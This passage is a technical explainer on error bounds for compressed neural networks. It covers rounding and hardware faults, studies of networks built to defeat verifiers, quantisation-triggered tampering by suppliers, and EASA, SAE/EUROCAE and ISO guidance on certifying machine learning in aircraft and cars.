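Hardware faults can be much larger than compression errors. An 8-bit signed format with two fractional bits stores the weight 0.75 as the integer 3. If radiation or a worn memory cell flips the bit worth 64, the integer becomes 67, which represents a weight of 16.75. For an input of 1, the neuron's output rises from 0.75 to 16.75. Engineers normally handle such faults with error-correcting memory or duplicate hardware, neither of which an error bound can replace.

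### The network in the proof and the network on the device

Even a chip with no faults may compute something slightly different from g. The certificate of Li and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic after the weights, biases and inputs are rounded. But a real device also has to store the running total while a neuron adds up its products, and that total may need rounding or may be too large to fit.

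Li and colleagues suggest using temporary registers with enough bits to hold totals that would otherwise not fit. The product of two signed 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a sum of 1,024 such products stays below 17 million, well within the 2.1 billion that a 32-bit register can hold. A signed 16-bit register can hold at most 32,767, which is less than the sum of two of the largest products, 32,768. If the hardware wraps around instead of clamping, that sum becomes −32,768.

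In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, and the order sometimes changes between runs.

Researchers first studied how rounding errors affect proofs about single networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took image classifiers that a supposedly exact verifier had checked and looked for cases at the edge of what it would certify. They found pairs of images that the running network labelled differently, even though the verifier had ruled out any change of label. They found such pairs for several standard implementations of the same network, each with its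 own pattern of rounding errors. They concluded that a verifier has to model the arithmetic of both the running network and its own calculations, and they named quantised networks as another solution.

Several verifiers already controlled their own rounding errors by 2025, so their statements about the exact mathematical network were correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that such statements may still not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. The paper presents digit classifiers built so that their behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

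Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration, on these networks. None detected the network that depended on precision or the hardest of those that depended on order. They also proved that ordinary interval arithmetic can miss the device's result if it adds numbers in a different order from the device. Interval arithmetic is reliable when it follows the device's order, precision and rounding rules, which is possible only if the device always computes in the same way. They suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general, and they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

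It would be wrong to infer that every certificate fails in practice. Murray asked whether the usual looseness of a certificate is enough to absorb rounding errors, and tested this on three image classifiers running in 32-bit floating point. False certificates did exist, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude while accuracy hardly changed. The certifier, which reasons about exact arithmetic, now issued false certificates for ordinary test images:

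| Classifier | Usual radius | False certificates found, original weights | False certificates found, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The counts are lower limits because the search can miss cases. For ordinarily trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding seems to be a minor issue at normal radii, but it becomes serious when the number format is coarse or someone has tampered with the weights. With 16-bit floating point, Murray found false certificates involving input changes of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits.

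Murray's remedy also suits compression bounds. It first establishes that no value overflows, then bounds the distance δ between the device's result and the exact one over all the inputs concerned, and adds δ to what the check requires. For a compressed network,

‖f(x) − device output‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − device output‖ ≤ e + δ

A standard estimate from numerical analysis gives a rough size for δ at one neuron. If a neuron adds n products in floating point, the rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹¹ for 16-bit ones. This holds for any order of addition, as long as nothing overflows or becomes too small for the format. For 100 products of at most 0.1 each, the limit is about 0.00006 with 32 bits and 0.5 with 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is larger than many of the compression errors in this field, so accumulating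 in 16-bit floating point could easily add more error than quantising the weights.

This estimate also gives some protection against networks that exploit the arithmetic. A network that relies on huge numbers cancelling each other has a huge sum of absolute values, so δ becomes large and the certificate fails instead of giving false reassurance. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate for which the search had found a counterexample. The extra requirement only slightly reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but additional measurements in higher precision recovered most of it. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that ran the tests is separate, unverified code.

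Integer hardware avoids most of these difficulties. Integer addition is exact if the register is wide enough, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as promising for a related reason, which is that its rounding errors have known limits. An engineer can write an exact simulation of the integer network and compare it with the device bit by bit. A single differing bit shows that the simulation is wrong, so this test is much stricter than checking whether two floating-point outputs agree within a tolerance.

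The activation functions need the same attention because a device may read tanh from a table or replace it with a few straight lines. Murray's theory does not cover tanh and the sigmoid because their floating-point versions add their own rounding errors. An SDP can account for the table's error, as in the earlier example of tanh and a clamped line, but the manufacturer's code has to match the table that the engineer analysed.

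### Tampering that appears only after quantisation

A supplier can also hide a fault that appears only when a user quantises the network, and researchers have built models with such faults.

An error bound could expose a fault that a supplier has put in the quantised network. If quantisation changes the output by 3 on some input in the input set, every valid bound is at least 3, so the network can't pass with a tolerance of 0.1. A large bound doesn't prove tampering, because the bound may be loose. A small bound rules out a large change, but only for inputs in the input set and for the rounding that the engineer modelled. If the supplier put the fault into the reference network too, the difference between the two networks stays small and the bound doesn't reveal the fault.

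No useful bound of this kind appears to exist for large language models. At the sixth-power growth described earlier, the SDP of Li and colleagues would take about 10²⁶ seconds for a language model with 400,000 neurons, even without the extra unknowns for attention layers. Norm products take far less computation, but the bounds they give were already too large to be useful for image classifiers. A box of numbers also poorly describes the set of all texts a user might type.

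### What aviation and automotive standards ask for

In aviation, the documents that would govern such evidence are still proposals and drafts. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal, NPA 2025-07, as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

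EASA has also been developing technical guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 includes learning assurance, which is evidence that the data and training process have produced a network that meets its requirements. EASA accepted comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026.

EASA's framework requires a definition of the operating conditions, known as the operational design domain. The input set of an error bound should cover every input that can occur in that domain. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, such as distance and speed, the domain may be close to a box. For a camera, the domain is defined by conditions such as rain, dusk and snow on the runway. Any box of pixel values that contains every image taken in those conditions consists almost entirely of meaningless noise, and a bound over that box will probably be too loose to use. An engineer could instead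 certify small boxes around many recorded images, but these boxes won't cover the whole domain.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. Their 2025 slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

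The draft standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. It also excludes functions at aviation's two highest design assurance levels, A and B. These levels rank functions by how serious a failure would be, from A, where it could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A compressed network in a level A flight control system would therefore fall outside the standard, however good its error bound.

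According to the slides, a deployed machine-learning model counts as software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides don't mention pruning or quantisation, but the same principle applies to both. A compressed network therefore has to meet the requirements itself, and resembling an approved reference isn't enough. The standard treats supporting hardware, such as sensors and memory, as ordinary hardware with random failures, so faults like the flipped bit need a separate analysis.

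An error bound could then be one step in the argument. Suppose the engineer has proved that the reference stays at least 0.50 away from any unsafe output, that compression adds at most 0.28 of error, and that the device adds at most 0.01. The compressed network on the device then stays at least 0.21 away from any unsafe output, as long as its inputs remain in the input set. An assessor could accept the proofs about the reference without asking the engineer to repeat them. The assessor would probably still want tests of the finished device, which are a good check on the model behind the bound.

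A certificate can also make software tools easier to qualify. In aviation, a developer who relies on a program's output without checking it may have to qualify the program by showing that it is trustworthy, which would be very hard for a commercial SDP solver. Because a separate, much smaller program can check the multipliers, the developer can focus on qualifying that program instead of the solver.

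A fixed feed-forward network in integer arithmetic always returns the same output for the same input, although the working group's page describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software. In terms of determinism, a quantised network may be easier to certify than its floating-point reference.

Road vehicles have a separate document on safety and artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. The mathematics of an error bound is the same for cars and aircraft, and both require connecting the reference network's test results to the network that runs on board.

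Regulators have little experience certifying machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US-funded research, describes uncertainty about how to do so with confidence. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA has worked on several certification projects, and its AI programme manager said that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. None of the papers on compression bounds reports a certified product that relied on such a bound.
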